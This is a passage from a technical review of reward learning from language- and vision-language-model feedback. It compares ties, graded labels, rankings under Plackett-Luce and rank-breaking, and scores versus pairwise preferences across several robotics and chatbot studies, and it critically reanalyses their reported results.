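Liu and colleagues found the opposite for text. They trained reward models for chatbots on 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points on held-out data of the same kind, but on a separate benchmark, results improved in some cases and worsened in others. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model can fit ties perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

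The disagreement may come from what a tie means in each case. Liu and colleagues derived their labels from a strong reward model's scores, so a tie could reflect two answers of nearly equal quality. In the prompt written by Wang and colleagues and adapted by Luu and colleagues, one answer covers both "there is no difference" and "unsure". Only the first is evidence that the rewards should be equal. If the labeler couldn't see the drawer, splitting the label pushes the two rewards closer together even though they may need to be far apart. A prompt with separate answers for the two cases would let the program split the label for true ties and discard the unsure answers.

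Graded labels gave larger gains than ties did. On the separate benchmark, a reward model built on a small Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy with two possible labels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. But Liu and colleagues generated these labels to match the strong model's probabilities on average. They suggest telling human labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. A VLM's "slightly better" might correspond to 60% or 95%, and a target of 0.75 would then be systematically wrong.

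The reward model can also predict ties as a third outcome. The Rao-Kupper model does this by adding a threshold λ to Bradley-Terry. With λ = 1.5 and equal rewards, each segment wins with probability 0.4 and the two tie with probability 0.2. Liu and colleagues argue against this approach because λ needs tuning and the agent has no use for a predicted chance of a tie.

### What to show the labeler

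A single image can show how far open a drawer is, but not whether it is opening or closing. Liang and colleagues note more generally that one frame shows how well a state fits the goal, a before-and-after pair shows the direction of change, and a complete recording is needed to judge an outcome. A single image is still enough for many tasks, because the reward model only has to learn which states are closer to the goal. This works best when the images come from all parts of an attempt, as they do for Wang and colleagues and for Klissarov and colleagues. If the labeler saw only final images, the reward model would have to extrapolate to all earlier states.

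The labeler and the reward model can use different kinds of data, because a label such as "the second moment is better" applies to any record of the two moments. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to pull a sleeve onto a person's arm. The VLM compared ordinary camera images, while the reward model learned from point clouds, sets of 3D positions measured by a depth camera.

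For PLARE, Luu and colleagues show Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each segment. They judged one frame too little to represent what the robot was doing, and 30 frames made each query much slower, so they settled on three after preliminary experiments.

To encourage exploration in NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues showed the labeler pairs of observation sequences and changed the prompt to discourage repetition. They used sequences because a single observation may not reveal that an agent is walking back and forth between two rooms. The agent then did about as well as one with a hand-built bonus for seeing new observations. However, performance collapsed when the reward model received only the current observation, because it could not detect repetition. Giving the labeler more information therefore helps only if the reward model also receives the information the labeler based its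 answer on.

In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) compress a whole attempt into one picture. They record the position of the robot's gripper at every step and draw its path over the final camera image, in a line that darkens from bright yellow at the start. When two attempts ended in nearly the same position, GPT-4o's labels were right 68% of the time without the drawn path and 84% with it. The final image alone was at a disadvantage because Singh and colleagues compared attempts by their total rewards, which depend on the whole path. It would also be at a disadvantage in any real task where a short, safe path matters.

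VARP raised success rates on its three Meta-World tasks from below 50% to around 80%, but not all of the gain came from the drawn paths. VARP also adds a term to the reward model's loss that favors rewards under which the current policy scores well, and this term also helped when tested with oracle labels and no drawings. Because the Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant in the reward free, raising every reward by the same amount reduces the loss without changing any preference probability. Something else, such as a bounded output, has to keep the rewards from climbing. In the drawings, objects can hide part of the path, an unusual camera angle can distort it, and a flat line doesn't show movement toward or away from the camera.

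### Training the policy without a reward model

PLARE skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the preferences, using a method from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023). The usual formula assumes that the labeler compares the total reward in two segments. If the only reward is for opening the drawer, two segments in which it stays shut count as equal, even if the arm moves toward the handle in one and away from it in the other. Most people would prefer the first. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that the labeler compares how close the actions come to what an ideal policy would do.

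The measure of this is the advantage, A(s, a), which compares action a in state s with how the ideal policy would do from the same state. In a common version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, the advantage has a simple relation to the ideal policy π:

A(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and α sets how much weight variety gets. Hejna and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. A segment's strength becomes the sum of γᵗ α log π(a | s) over its steps, where t is the step number. The loss is again −log P of the labeler's answer.

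The Bradley-Terry formula uses the exponential of each segment's strength. With α and γ both equal to 1, that exponential is the product of the segment's action probabilities. If the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other segment 0.2 and 0.3, the products are 0.20 and 0.06. The predicted probability of the preference is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. The free constant also disappears, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together.

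Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on an existing dataset of 2,500 attempts, about half of them successful. Gemini labeled 10,000 pairs of segments for each task. Averaged across the four tasks, PLARE succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 61.7% for a version of Wang and colleagues' system trained on the same labels and 51.9% for a policy that imitated the dataset. PLARE's policy training reached 78.3% with oracle labels. On a real robot arm, with 1,000 labeled pairs per task, PLARE also did best at lifting a banana and opening a drawer, though each method had only ten attempts per task.

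The comparison somewhat favors PLARE. Luu and colleagues reported its best result for each task over several settings of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. With one setting for all four tasks, its average would be 68.7%, still well ahead. They also acknowledged that the reward model in Wang and colleagues' system might need more tuning to work with a fixed dataset.

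In that setting, Venkataraman and colleagues trained a reward model on Gemini-style comparisons, used it to label an entire dataset and then trained a policy on the result. On the drawer task, with a dataset of purely random actions, the policy succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 4% for imitating the dataset. Because the reward model scores the whole dataset, reinforcement learning can combine fragments of bad attempts into a good policy. PLARE learns only from the segments in its labeled pairs, but it is simpler and faster. Training on the drawer task took 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for the system with a reward model.

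### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Most of these systems draw pairs at random, which can waste many queries early in training. If 95 out of 100 stored images show a shut drawer, about 90% of random pairs will show a shut drawer in both images. The labeler can only call such a pair a tie or pick one image for an irrelevant reason.

One alternative is to label pairs on which several reward models disagree. Suppose three reward models, trained on the same labels from different starting points, predict that B will win with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At least two of them must be far off, and a label would help correct them. If all three predict 0.5, the pair may be a real tie. Wang and colleagues already train three reward models and could compute this disagreement without any extra queries. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs for their human labelers this way, but on some tasks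 the method did worse than choosing at random.

The pairs that would improve the reward model most are often close calls, which a VLM may label wrongly. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini makes more mistakes when two images are similar, so a rule that selects close calls could add many wrong labels to the training data. They left the problem to future work and suggested looking for queries that are both informative and easy to answer. For the drawer, a pair showing it shut and halfway open might be a better query than two images in which its position differs by a few millimeters.

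Liang and colleagues describe a recent method, RAPID, that selects diverse pairs and stops asking once the learned reward has stabilized. This adapts the number of queries to the task, whereas Wang and colleagues set the same maximum of 20,000 for all three of their Meta-World tasks.

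## Asking for a ranking of several behaviors

A language model can rank three, five or seven segments in a single reply. A ranking of K segments implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, so three segments give three preferences, four give six and five give ten. Ten preferences from one ranking give less information than ten separate labels because they all come from the same answer.

### Getting a complete order in one call

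Chatbot researchers used language models this way before anyone tried it on robots. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. A similar prompt in *Are You Sure?* (2024) asks the model to write a few words on the merits and drawbacks of each of seven responses, then rank them without omitting any.

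Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, applied the idea to images of a robot arm. Their prompt states the goal and requires a complete ranking of the images from best to worst, "even if differences are subtle". It doesn't ask for an explanation. The program discards any reply that isn't a valid ordering of the images.

Forcing a complete order can produce many meaningless labels. Suppose again that 95 out of 100 stored images show a shut drawer. In a random group of five, about nine of the ten implied pairs will compare one shut drawer with another. Wang and colleagues let the labeler answer −1 for such a pair, but a labeler asked for a complete ranking has to put the shut drawers in some order, and the reward model trains on the result. If the order is random, the errors tend to cancel out. If it follows something irrelevant, such as the gripper's position, the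 reward model will learn that instead. In their prompt for a door-closing task, Katkuri and colleagues tell the model to judge the door's angle and not the gripper's position.

A program can also build a ranking from pairwise answers. *Listwise Reward Estimation* inserts each new segment into a sorted list by binary search. If seven segments are already in order, three comparisons are enough to place an eighth, and its position implies a preference between it and each of the other seven. The labeler compares only two segments at a time, but one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong half of the list.

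### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best segment, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, a segment's chance of being picked is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of the rewards of all the remaining segments, including itself. With only two segments, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

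Take three images of the drawer: C, fully open, B, halfway open, and A, shut. Suppose the reward model currently gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probability of the ranking C, B, A is

7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The last image has no competition, so its factor is 1. The loss is again the negative log, here 0.72.

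### Splitting the ranking into pairs

Rank-breaking adds up the Bradley-Terry losses for the preferences the ranking implies, here C over B, B over A and C over A. Their probabilities are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. The product is 0.471, slightly less than the 0.486 under Plackett-Luce, and the loss is 0.75. OpenAI used rank-breaking on human rankings to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

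The two numbers differ because rank-breaking treats the pairs as independent. If the labeler ranks C above B and B above A, then C must also be above A, but rank-breaking still counts that third preference as a separate observation with a probability of 0.881. The table shows the effect on all six possible rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Plackett-Luce probability | Product of the three pairwise probabilities |
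|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, C, A | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, A, C | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| A, B, C | 0.024 | 0.009 |

The Plackett-Luce probabilities add up to 1, while the products add up to about 0.87. The remaining 0.13 is the probability that three separate queries give circular answers, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, which a ranking can't contain.

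Rank-breaking still works because each pair, taken alone, has the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives it. C is above A in the first three rankings in the table, and the Plackett-Luce probabilities of those rankings add up to 0.881, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability that C beats A. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes treating the pairs as Bradley-Terry data, which ignores the dependence among pairs from the same ranking.

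This requires complete rankings. If the labeler gives only a partial order, counting every implied pair equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes, as Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. Suppose the labeler names only the worst of the three images. A is the worst with probability 0.702 and C with probability 0.053, so among the answers that name either one, C beats A 93% of the time instead of 88%. The fitted gap between their rewards would be 2.58 when the true gap is 2. A prompt that let the labeler leave some images unordered could cause this kind of error, unless the program weighted the pairs to correct for it.

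The two losses also respond differently to mistakes. Suppose five images have rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the labeler wrongly ranks the worst one first. Plackett-Luce treats this as one unlikely choice and pulls that image's reward upward with a strength of 0.99. Rank-breaking treats it as four unlikely pairs and pulls with a strength of 3.55. For a correct ranking, the pulls on the top image are much closer, at 0.36 for Plackett-Luce and 0.45 for rank-breaking. Plackett-Luce has no such advantage when the labeler ranks the best image last, because it then counts four separate failures to choose that image. The downward pulls are 3.39 for Plackett-Luce and 3.55 for rank-breaking.

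### What theory predicts

The gain from longer lists depends on the labeler ranking items rather than only naming a favorite. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), Saha and Gopalan studied how many queries it takes to find a nearly best item. If each answer names only the winner of a group, larger groups do not improve on the best rate achievable with pairs, but ranking the top few items reduces the number of queries. Consistent with this, Palan and colleagues found in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) that, in experiments with a driving task and a lunar lander, learning from full rankings of three options worked as well as learning from the favorite among five.

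Full rankings can be fitted whole with a Plackett-Luce model or split into pairs first. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods converge on the correct reward, but that the Plackett-Luce fit is statistically more efficient, meaning that with many rankings its estimates vary less from one dataset to another. In their simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the Plackett-Luce fit had the smaller error with lists of four and of nine, and the difference was larger with nine.

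The proof makes the strong assumptions that the labeler's answers follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be learned. A network that learns a reward from camera images has to learn the features as well. For limited data, the bounds that Zhu and colleagues could prove favor splitting rankings into pairs. The error bound for the Plackett-Luce fit contains a factor of K², or 25 for lists of five, which the bound for split pairs doesn't have. They think this factor probably comes from a loose proof.

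Several earlier guarantees for learning a reward from rankings, including Zhu and colleagues', did not improve as the rankings got longer. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove one that does. They measure the suboptimality gap, the difference in true reward between the best action and the one that the learned reward selects. After T rankings of K items each, with d features, their upper bound on the gap is roughly proportional to

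d / √(T × K)

By this formula, rankings of five behaviors need two-fifths as many queries as pairwise comparisons do for the same guarantee. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the tenfold reduction you would expect from counting the ten pairs each ranking implies.

This result also assumes a linear reward and Plackett-Luce labels. The algorithm has to choose each group to maximize the uncertainty in the current reward estimates for its items, and T has to be large enough to make a second term in the bound negligible. In the Plackett-Luce version, that second term grows with K⁴, so with few queries the guarantee can get worse as the lists get longer.

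The bounds for rank-breaking and Plackett-Luce have the same main term, but rank-breaking has a smaller second term. Rank-breaking also did better in simulations. With groups of up to five behaviors, its gap after 200 rankings was 0.02, compared with 0.04 for Plackett-Luce. With groups of ten, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds for Plackett-Luce.

This result and that of Zhu and colleagues seem to conflict because the two teams tested different things. Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same rankings, while Lee, Yi and Oh also used each method to choose which items to rank next. Under Plackett-Luce, that choice requires averaging over all the rankings the labeler might give, which they approximated with five random samples. They attribute rank-breaking's better results to the fact that it doesn't need this approximation. That reason doesn't apply when a program picks the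 images at random, as Katkuri and colleagues' program does. Longer rankings still helped in the simulations when Lee, Yi and Oh picked the items at random.

They found the same benefit with real text, including the questions and answers from Nectar, but they used rankings from a reward model instead of GPT-4. All of these experiments assume the Plackett-Luce model, in which the chance of putting C above A is the same whether the list has two items or ten. This may not hold for a VLM, because one that compares two images well may make more mistakes when it ranks five.

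### Rankings of robot images

Katkuri and colleagues tested listwise labels from a VLM in reinforcement learning. The labeler was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which they chose for its balance of performance and cost and ran with reasoning turned off. In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the arm was transparent in the images.

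Each run lasted 100,000 steps, in 200 rounds of 500. The first 18 rounds were a warm-up without labels. In each of the other 182, the program drew four groups of images at random from everything the arm had done so far and sent each group to the labeler. The researchers compared four ways of using the labeler:

- Plackett-Luce, with rankings of three, four or five images
- rank-breaking, with the same ranking prompt and the same list lengths
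- single-call pairs, where the labeler compares two images and has to choose one
- Wang and colleagues' two-call method, where the labeler may also answer that it is unsure

Every method therefore received 728 groups per run, whether a group held two images or five. Each setting ran with five random seeds, and each final policy was tested on 20 attempts. The table gives the mean success rate, with the standard error across seeds. The last column is the unweighted average of the three tasks, and the oracle row is the reference without a VLM.

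| Method | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% ± 10.7 | 40% ± 16.4 | 22% ± 5.6 | 45% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% ± 3.7 | 48% ± 19.3 | 41% ± 18.4 | 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% ± 10.2 | 54% ± 13.2 | 26% ± 6.2 | 54% |
| Rank-breaking, 3 images | 83% ± 3.4 | 44% ± 18.7 | 36% ± 13.2 | 54% |
| Rank-breaking, 4 images | 84% ± 9.1 | 52% ± 16.0 | 45% ± 8.2 | 60% |
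| Rank-breaking, 5 images | 89% ± 7.1 | 47% ± 22.0 | 7% ± 4.4 | 48% |
| Pairs, one call | 89% ± 5.1 | 39% ± 20.5 | 38% ± 15.9 | 55% |
| Pairs, two calls | 92% ± 4.9 | 39% ± 16.2 | 28% ± 12.3 | 53% |
| Oracle | 86% ± 10.4 | 100% ± 0.0 | 88% ± 8.0 | 91% |

According to the abstract, in every environment at least one Plackett-Luce list length "consistently performs with or outperforms other methods" in mean success rate. In the table, Plackett-Luce outperforms the other methods only at closing the door, where it reached 54% with five images. On the drawer task, both kinds of pairwise label beat the best Plackett-Luce setting, with 92% and 89% against 86%. Rank-breaking with four images led on the button task, with 45% against 41%.

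The abstract also reports that Plackett-Luce matched the oracle on the drawer task. Both averaged 86%, but the oracle's average includes one run that reached only 45%. Its other four runs reached at least 90%.

Using the best list length for each task also favors the listwise methods in the comparison, because Plackett-Luce was tested at three lengths per task and each pairwise method in only one configuration. With the length fixed at four, Plackett-Luce trailed single-call pairs by 3 points on the drawer and led by 9 on the door and 3 on the button.

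None of these differences is reliable. On the door-closing task, the gap between Plackett-Luce with five images and single-call pairs on the same seed ranged from 60 points in favor of Plackett-Luce to 60 points in favor of pairs. Apart from a separate test with a single query per round, Katkuri and colleagues ran significance tests only between Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking at equal list lengths. One of the nine comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. It was for pressing the button with five images, where Plackett-Luce reached 26% and rank-breaking 7%, and correcting for multiple tests raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.405. They nevertheless take this result as a cautious sign that keeping the full ranking can help with longer lists.

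Five seeds are also too few to show that the methods are equal. On the door task with four images, Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking would have had to differ by about 50 points to reach significance even in the uncorrected test.

### Why ten pairs did not beat one

A run with lists of five gave the reward model up to 7,280 implied preferences, compared with at most 728 from pairs. But lists of five did no better than single-call pairs on the drawer task and worse on the button task with either loss. They did better only on the door task. This is partly because the ten preferences in a ranking overlap, and Lee, Yi and Oh's formula would predict a benefit closer to that of 2.5 times as many pairs. However, the overlap would explain only a smaller gain, and the experiment found no consistent gain.

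Longer lists may also have been harder to label. Katkuri and colleagues had expected a tradeoff, since a larger group is more likely to contain images that look alike and the VLM has to consider them all together. The distinctions could be fine in the button task, where the prompt instructed the model to compare how much of the button's gray shaft was still visible, and to look at the position of the gripper's fingertips only if the shafts appeared equal. With reasoning turned off and no request for an analysis, the model had little opportunity to reason through five images. Katkuri and colleagues suggest combining rankings with the two-step prompt from Wang and colleagues, but they didn't measure how accurate the rankings were at each length, so we can't tell from their results whether the labels got worse or good labels were used ineffectively.

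The choice of images may matter more than the length of the list. In a small additional experiment on the drawer task, with one ranking of three images per round, the researchers compared random groups with groups chosen to show different stages of progress. Across three seeds, success was 27% with random groups and 93% with varied ones. The random groups were somewhat unlucky in those runs, since two more seeds with random groups reached 85% and 80%. Variety alone was not enough on the door task, where one varied group per round gave 25% success and five gave 62%.

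It is unclear how far these results apply beyond the three tasks. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several tasks and camera positions to find ones the VLMs could judge, and scenes where the arm had to grasp an object caused particular trouble. When they used a much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a target-reaching task, the arm never succeeded.

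## Scores against comparisons in the same training setup

Three teams have compared agents trained on scores from a language model or vision-language model with agents trained on its pairwise preferences. Preferences worked better in the two 2024 studies, and scores worked better in the 2025 study. Each team also changed something besides the kind of label, and those changes explain much of the disagreement between the results.

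### Decimals against preferences on seven tasks

Wang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained agents on three Meta-World tasks (opening a drawer, sweeping a cube into a hole and pushing a soccer ball into a goal) and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three more tasks involved materials that change shape: folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a container of water without spilling. Gemini Pro labeled every task except cloth folding, which it judged poorly, so GPT-4V was used for both the preferences and the scores on that task.

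On each task, scores and preferences had the same number of queries on the same schedule. The maximum number of queries ranged from 500 for the cloth task, because access to GPT-4V was limited, to 20,000 for each Meta-World task. The reward models had the same design, and the policies trained with the same settings. Both prompts used the same description of the goal and let the labeler write an analysis before answering. The two methods differed in the question and the loss, which was squared error for scores from 0 to 1 and the Bradley-Terry loss for preferences.

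On all seven tasks, agents trained on preferences did better than agents trained on scores, averaged over five seeds. They also did at least as well as agents trained on oracle preferences on every task except folding the cloth, and did better on the sweeping task. Wang and colleagues suspect that they did better on sweeping because the benchmark's reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which an agent doesn't need to do to push it into a hole.

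Two details of the setup favored preferences. A preference query shows two images and a score query shows one, so with 20,000 queries the labeler saw up to 40,000 images for preferences and 20,000 for scores. Some of the shared goal descriptions also suit comparisons better. The description "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole" helps the labeler rank two images but not decide which images should score 1. The same is true of the water task, where the container should be "as close to the red circle as possible".

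The wording can't explain the result on the drawer task, where the goal was simply "to open the drawer". The likelier cause is that the reward model trained on scores collapsed to zero.

### Four domains, with a reward model on one side only

Klissarov and colleagues tested more varied tasks, with ten seeds per result. They used five of the hardest MiniWob tasks, the word game Wordle with a list of 200 words, NetHack, and the same three Meta-World tasks as Wang and colleagues. They trained the policies using existing settings for each domain, which they didn't tune.

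Preferences were the only kind of feedback that produced useful rewards in all four domains. Scores from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on MiniWob, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell much further behind in NetHack.

The agent received the scores directly, while the preferences went through a reward model. This difference could matter a great deal in a long game, because a reward model averages out some of the labeler's inconsistency before it reaches the agent. The comparison didn't include a reward model trained on the 0-to-5 scores, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from not having a reward model.

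For NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues reused the training setup from Motif, their earlier system, which divides the learned reward by the cube of the number of times the agent has seen the same observation in that episode. A reward of 1 becomes 1/8 on the second sighting and 1/27 on the third, so the agent gains little by standing still in a promising place. A fair comparison must divide direct scores in the same way.

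In Meta-World, the preference prompt has PaliGemma judge each image separately, answering whether it satisfies the task. The preference has to come from these two answers, so it is closer to a pair of two-level ratings than to a judgment of which image is better. The Meta-World result is therefore weak evidence for comparisons over scores. It mainly contrasts simple judgments, which trained a reward model, with scores from 0 to 5, which didn't.

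### Ratings against preferences

Luu and colleagues also used the three Meta-World tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the labeler, and added 20 kitchen tasks from ALFRED. Ten were to pick up an object, four to put one somewhere, four to cool one in the fridge and two to rinse one under the tap. They allowed 10,000 queries for each Meta-World task, half as many as Wang and colleagues allowed, and 1,500 for all of ALFRED. They used the same policy training settings for every method and averaged results over three runs.

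The preference side of the comparison used Wang and colleagues' own code, which did about as well as in their original paper on the drawer and sweeping tasks but worse on the soccer task.

Ratings beat preferences on six of the seven task groups, counting each type of kitchen task as one group, and roughly tied on the drawer. In ALFRED, the agents trained on preferences learned almost nothing. Luu and colleagues attribute this to having only 75 preferences per task, each of which gives only the order of two segments.

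The table sets the three studies side by side.

| | Wang and colleagues | Klissarov and colleagues | Luu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Gemini Pro, or GPT-4V for the cloth | Llama 3 for text, PaliGemma for images | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Form of the score | Decimal from 0 to 1 | Number from 0 to 5 | Named levels, such as "bad", "average" and "good" |
| From score to reward | Reward model, squared error | Straight to the agent | Reward model, with a loss built for imbalance and wrong labels |
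| Queries | 500 to 20,000 per task, equal for both | Scores as rewards, preferences on a sample of observations | 10,000 per Meta-World task, 1,500 for all of ALFRED |
| Runs per result | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Better label | Preferences on all 7 tasks | Preferences, by a small margin on MiniWob | Ratings on 6 of 7 groups, with a tie on the drawer |

In each study, the method that the team was proposing or had worked on before performed better. Even without bad faith, people naturally put more work into their own method than into the one they compare it with, and that difference is visible here. Wang and colleagues gave scores a plain regression loss and no protection against imbalance, while Luu and colleagues spent much of their paper on making training on ratings work well.

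### One query, twelve labels

The ALFRED result depends on how you count labels. Gemini rates every action in a segment when given the rating prompt, but only picks the better of two segments when given the pairwise prompt.

One of the example segments in the paper has 12 actions, so a single query returned 12 ratings. A pairwise query about two such segments covers 24 actions and returns one label. If all segments were that long, 1,500 rating queries would produce 18,000 ratings, or 900 per task, while 1,500 pairwise queries would produce at most 75 preferences per task. The number of preferences would probably be lower, because the program discards every pair that Gemini can't decide.

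The ratings from one reply aren't independent, so 900 of them carry less information than 900 separate judgments. But they also identify which action deserved credit. In the run where the agent fetched a mug, the action that picked it up got its own "good". With pairwise labels, the reward model would have to infer which of the 24 actions made the difference, from only 75 labels per task.

The rating prompt also contains more guidance. Its definition of "average" tells Gemini to give credit for critical steps, while the pairwise prompt has no such hint. Luu and colleagues say ratings beat the benchmark's own reward on picking up and placing objects because of the analysis in their prompt. A pairwise prompt with the same hint, asking which segment is better at each stage, might have performed much better than the one they used.

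In the ALFRED experiments, the rating system performed better than the pairwise system when each used 1,500 queries, but this is poor evidence that a rating is a better label than a preference.

The problem does not arise in Meta-World, where each segment is a single image and each query returns one label. If anything, the pairwise queries had an advantage because they covered twice as many images. The soccer result is less convincing because the preference method did worse than it had in its original evaluation. The sweeping task is the best evidence for ratings, since the preference method did about as well as it had originally and ratings still did better.

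In the sweeping comparison, the goal for ratings was to "place the green cube so that it lies on the square hole", while preferences kept the wording about minimizing the distance. Each wording suits its kind of label, which seems fair, but it means the labeler was answering different questions. Luu and colleagues also varied the number of rating levels between tasks and had tested two, three and four on this one, while the preference method had no equivalent setting to adjust.

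### Why decimals collapsed and ratings didn't

The two robotics papers reach opposite conclusions, but their results on the drawer task are more alike than those conclusions suggest. Decimal scores failed there with plain regression, and ratings also failed until Luu and colleagues fixed the method. After the fix, ratings only matched preferences.

Luu and colleagues point out that the imbalance that caused this trouble affects comparisons less. When nearly all the stored images show a shut drawer, most scores are 0, and the reward model trains on all of them. Most random pairs are uninformative too, but the program discards the ones Gemini calls ties. This wastes many queries, but it also balances the training data.

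If this is the main reason, a fair amount of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for preferences came from how the program treated the labels. Balanced batches could give decimals similar protection. But neither team trained on decimals with balanced batches, so the named levels themselves may have helped. A VLM may apply a word like "average" more consistently than it chooses between 0.4 and 0.6.

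The labeler matters as well. On the sweeping task, preferences from Gemini Pro trained agents that beat the oracle's. Klissarov and colleagues got a success rate of only 15% on the same task with preferences from PaliGemma, a much smaller model. The setups weren't identical, since Wang and colleagues had hidden the robot arm and asked for a real comparison. But when Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma further on about 100 images from the task with captions by GPT-4o, the success rate rose considerably. Better understanding of the images thus made a large difference even though the kind of label stayed the same. A comparison of scores and preferences that uses a weak labeler may reflect that labeler's limits more than the difference between the two kinds of label.

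### A closer match with human labels

The two kinds of label are easier to compare when nobody has to train an agent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both from people for the same chatbot answers. Their team at Nvidia is separate from the one behind the drawer experiments. For each prompt, the labelers saw two answers, rated the helpfulness of each on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and marked it as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Ties weren't allowed. The team removed pairs on which the labelers disagreed too much or canceled each other out, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

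All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher reward.

| How the reward model trained | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5% |
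| Bradley-Terry with a margin for strength | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with the loss scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression on ratings, then scaled Bradley-Terry on preferences | 93.7% |
| Regression on ratings, then scaled Bradley-Terry on pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry on preferences, then regression on ratings | 92.2% |

Scaling multiplies the loss for a pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. If the two answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 and the labeler prefers the first, the usual loss is 0.37. If the labeler rates the first answer "much better", the loss becomes 1.11, as if the pair had appeared three times in the data.

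Models trained on ratings scored 1.5 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on ordinary preferences, but the gap shrank to 0.3 once the loss accounted for the strength of each preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the label. The remaining 0.3 points equal about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs, if all pairs counted equally. The team also used RewardBench scores to pick the best of up to four saved versions of each model, which makes differences of that size meaningless.

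The table also shows the effect of the question put to the labeler separately from the effect of the loss. Training the regression model on pairs made from the existing ratings did not improve it (92.9% against 93.0%), but training it on the labelers' direct comparisons did (93.7%). The comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings lack, since the labelers agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

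The same pattern appeared when the team trained chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs without a reward model. They trained one chatbot on the direct comparisons and another on pairs derived from ratings, using the same setup and the same search for good settings. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, the comparison-trained chatbot scored 52.8 and the ratings-trained one 47.7. On AlpacaEval, a similar test with easier requests, they scored 40.4 and 32.6 respectively. The direct comparisons were clearly the better training data for DPO, although the original Llama model scored higher than both chatbots on Arena Hard, at 55.7, and between them on AlpacaEval, at 38.1. These results don't show that ratings are worse in general, because DPO can't use them in their original form.

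These results don't transfer directly to a VLM that scores one image at a time. The human labelers saw both answers while rating them, so their ratings were partly comparative, and each labeler chose between the answers after rating both. As a result, the two kinds of label were closely related, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in ratings. Gemini, in contrast, scored an image of a half-open drawer without another image to compare it with.

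### When differences help, in theory

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, remove the question of how people or models answer. They assume that the numerical scores already exist and ask whether a reward model should fit each score or the differences between scores. Suppose the scores come in groups, such as several answers to the same prompt. For a prompt x with answers a and a′, and scores r and r′, the two losses average these errors:

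fitting scores: [f(x, a) − r]²

fitting differences: [(f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′)]²

Here f is the reward model. The difference loss helps when the labeler gives some groups higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to the answers.

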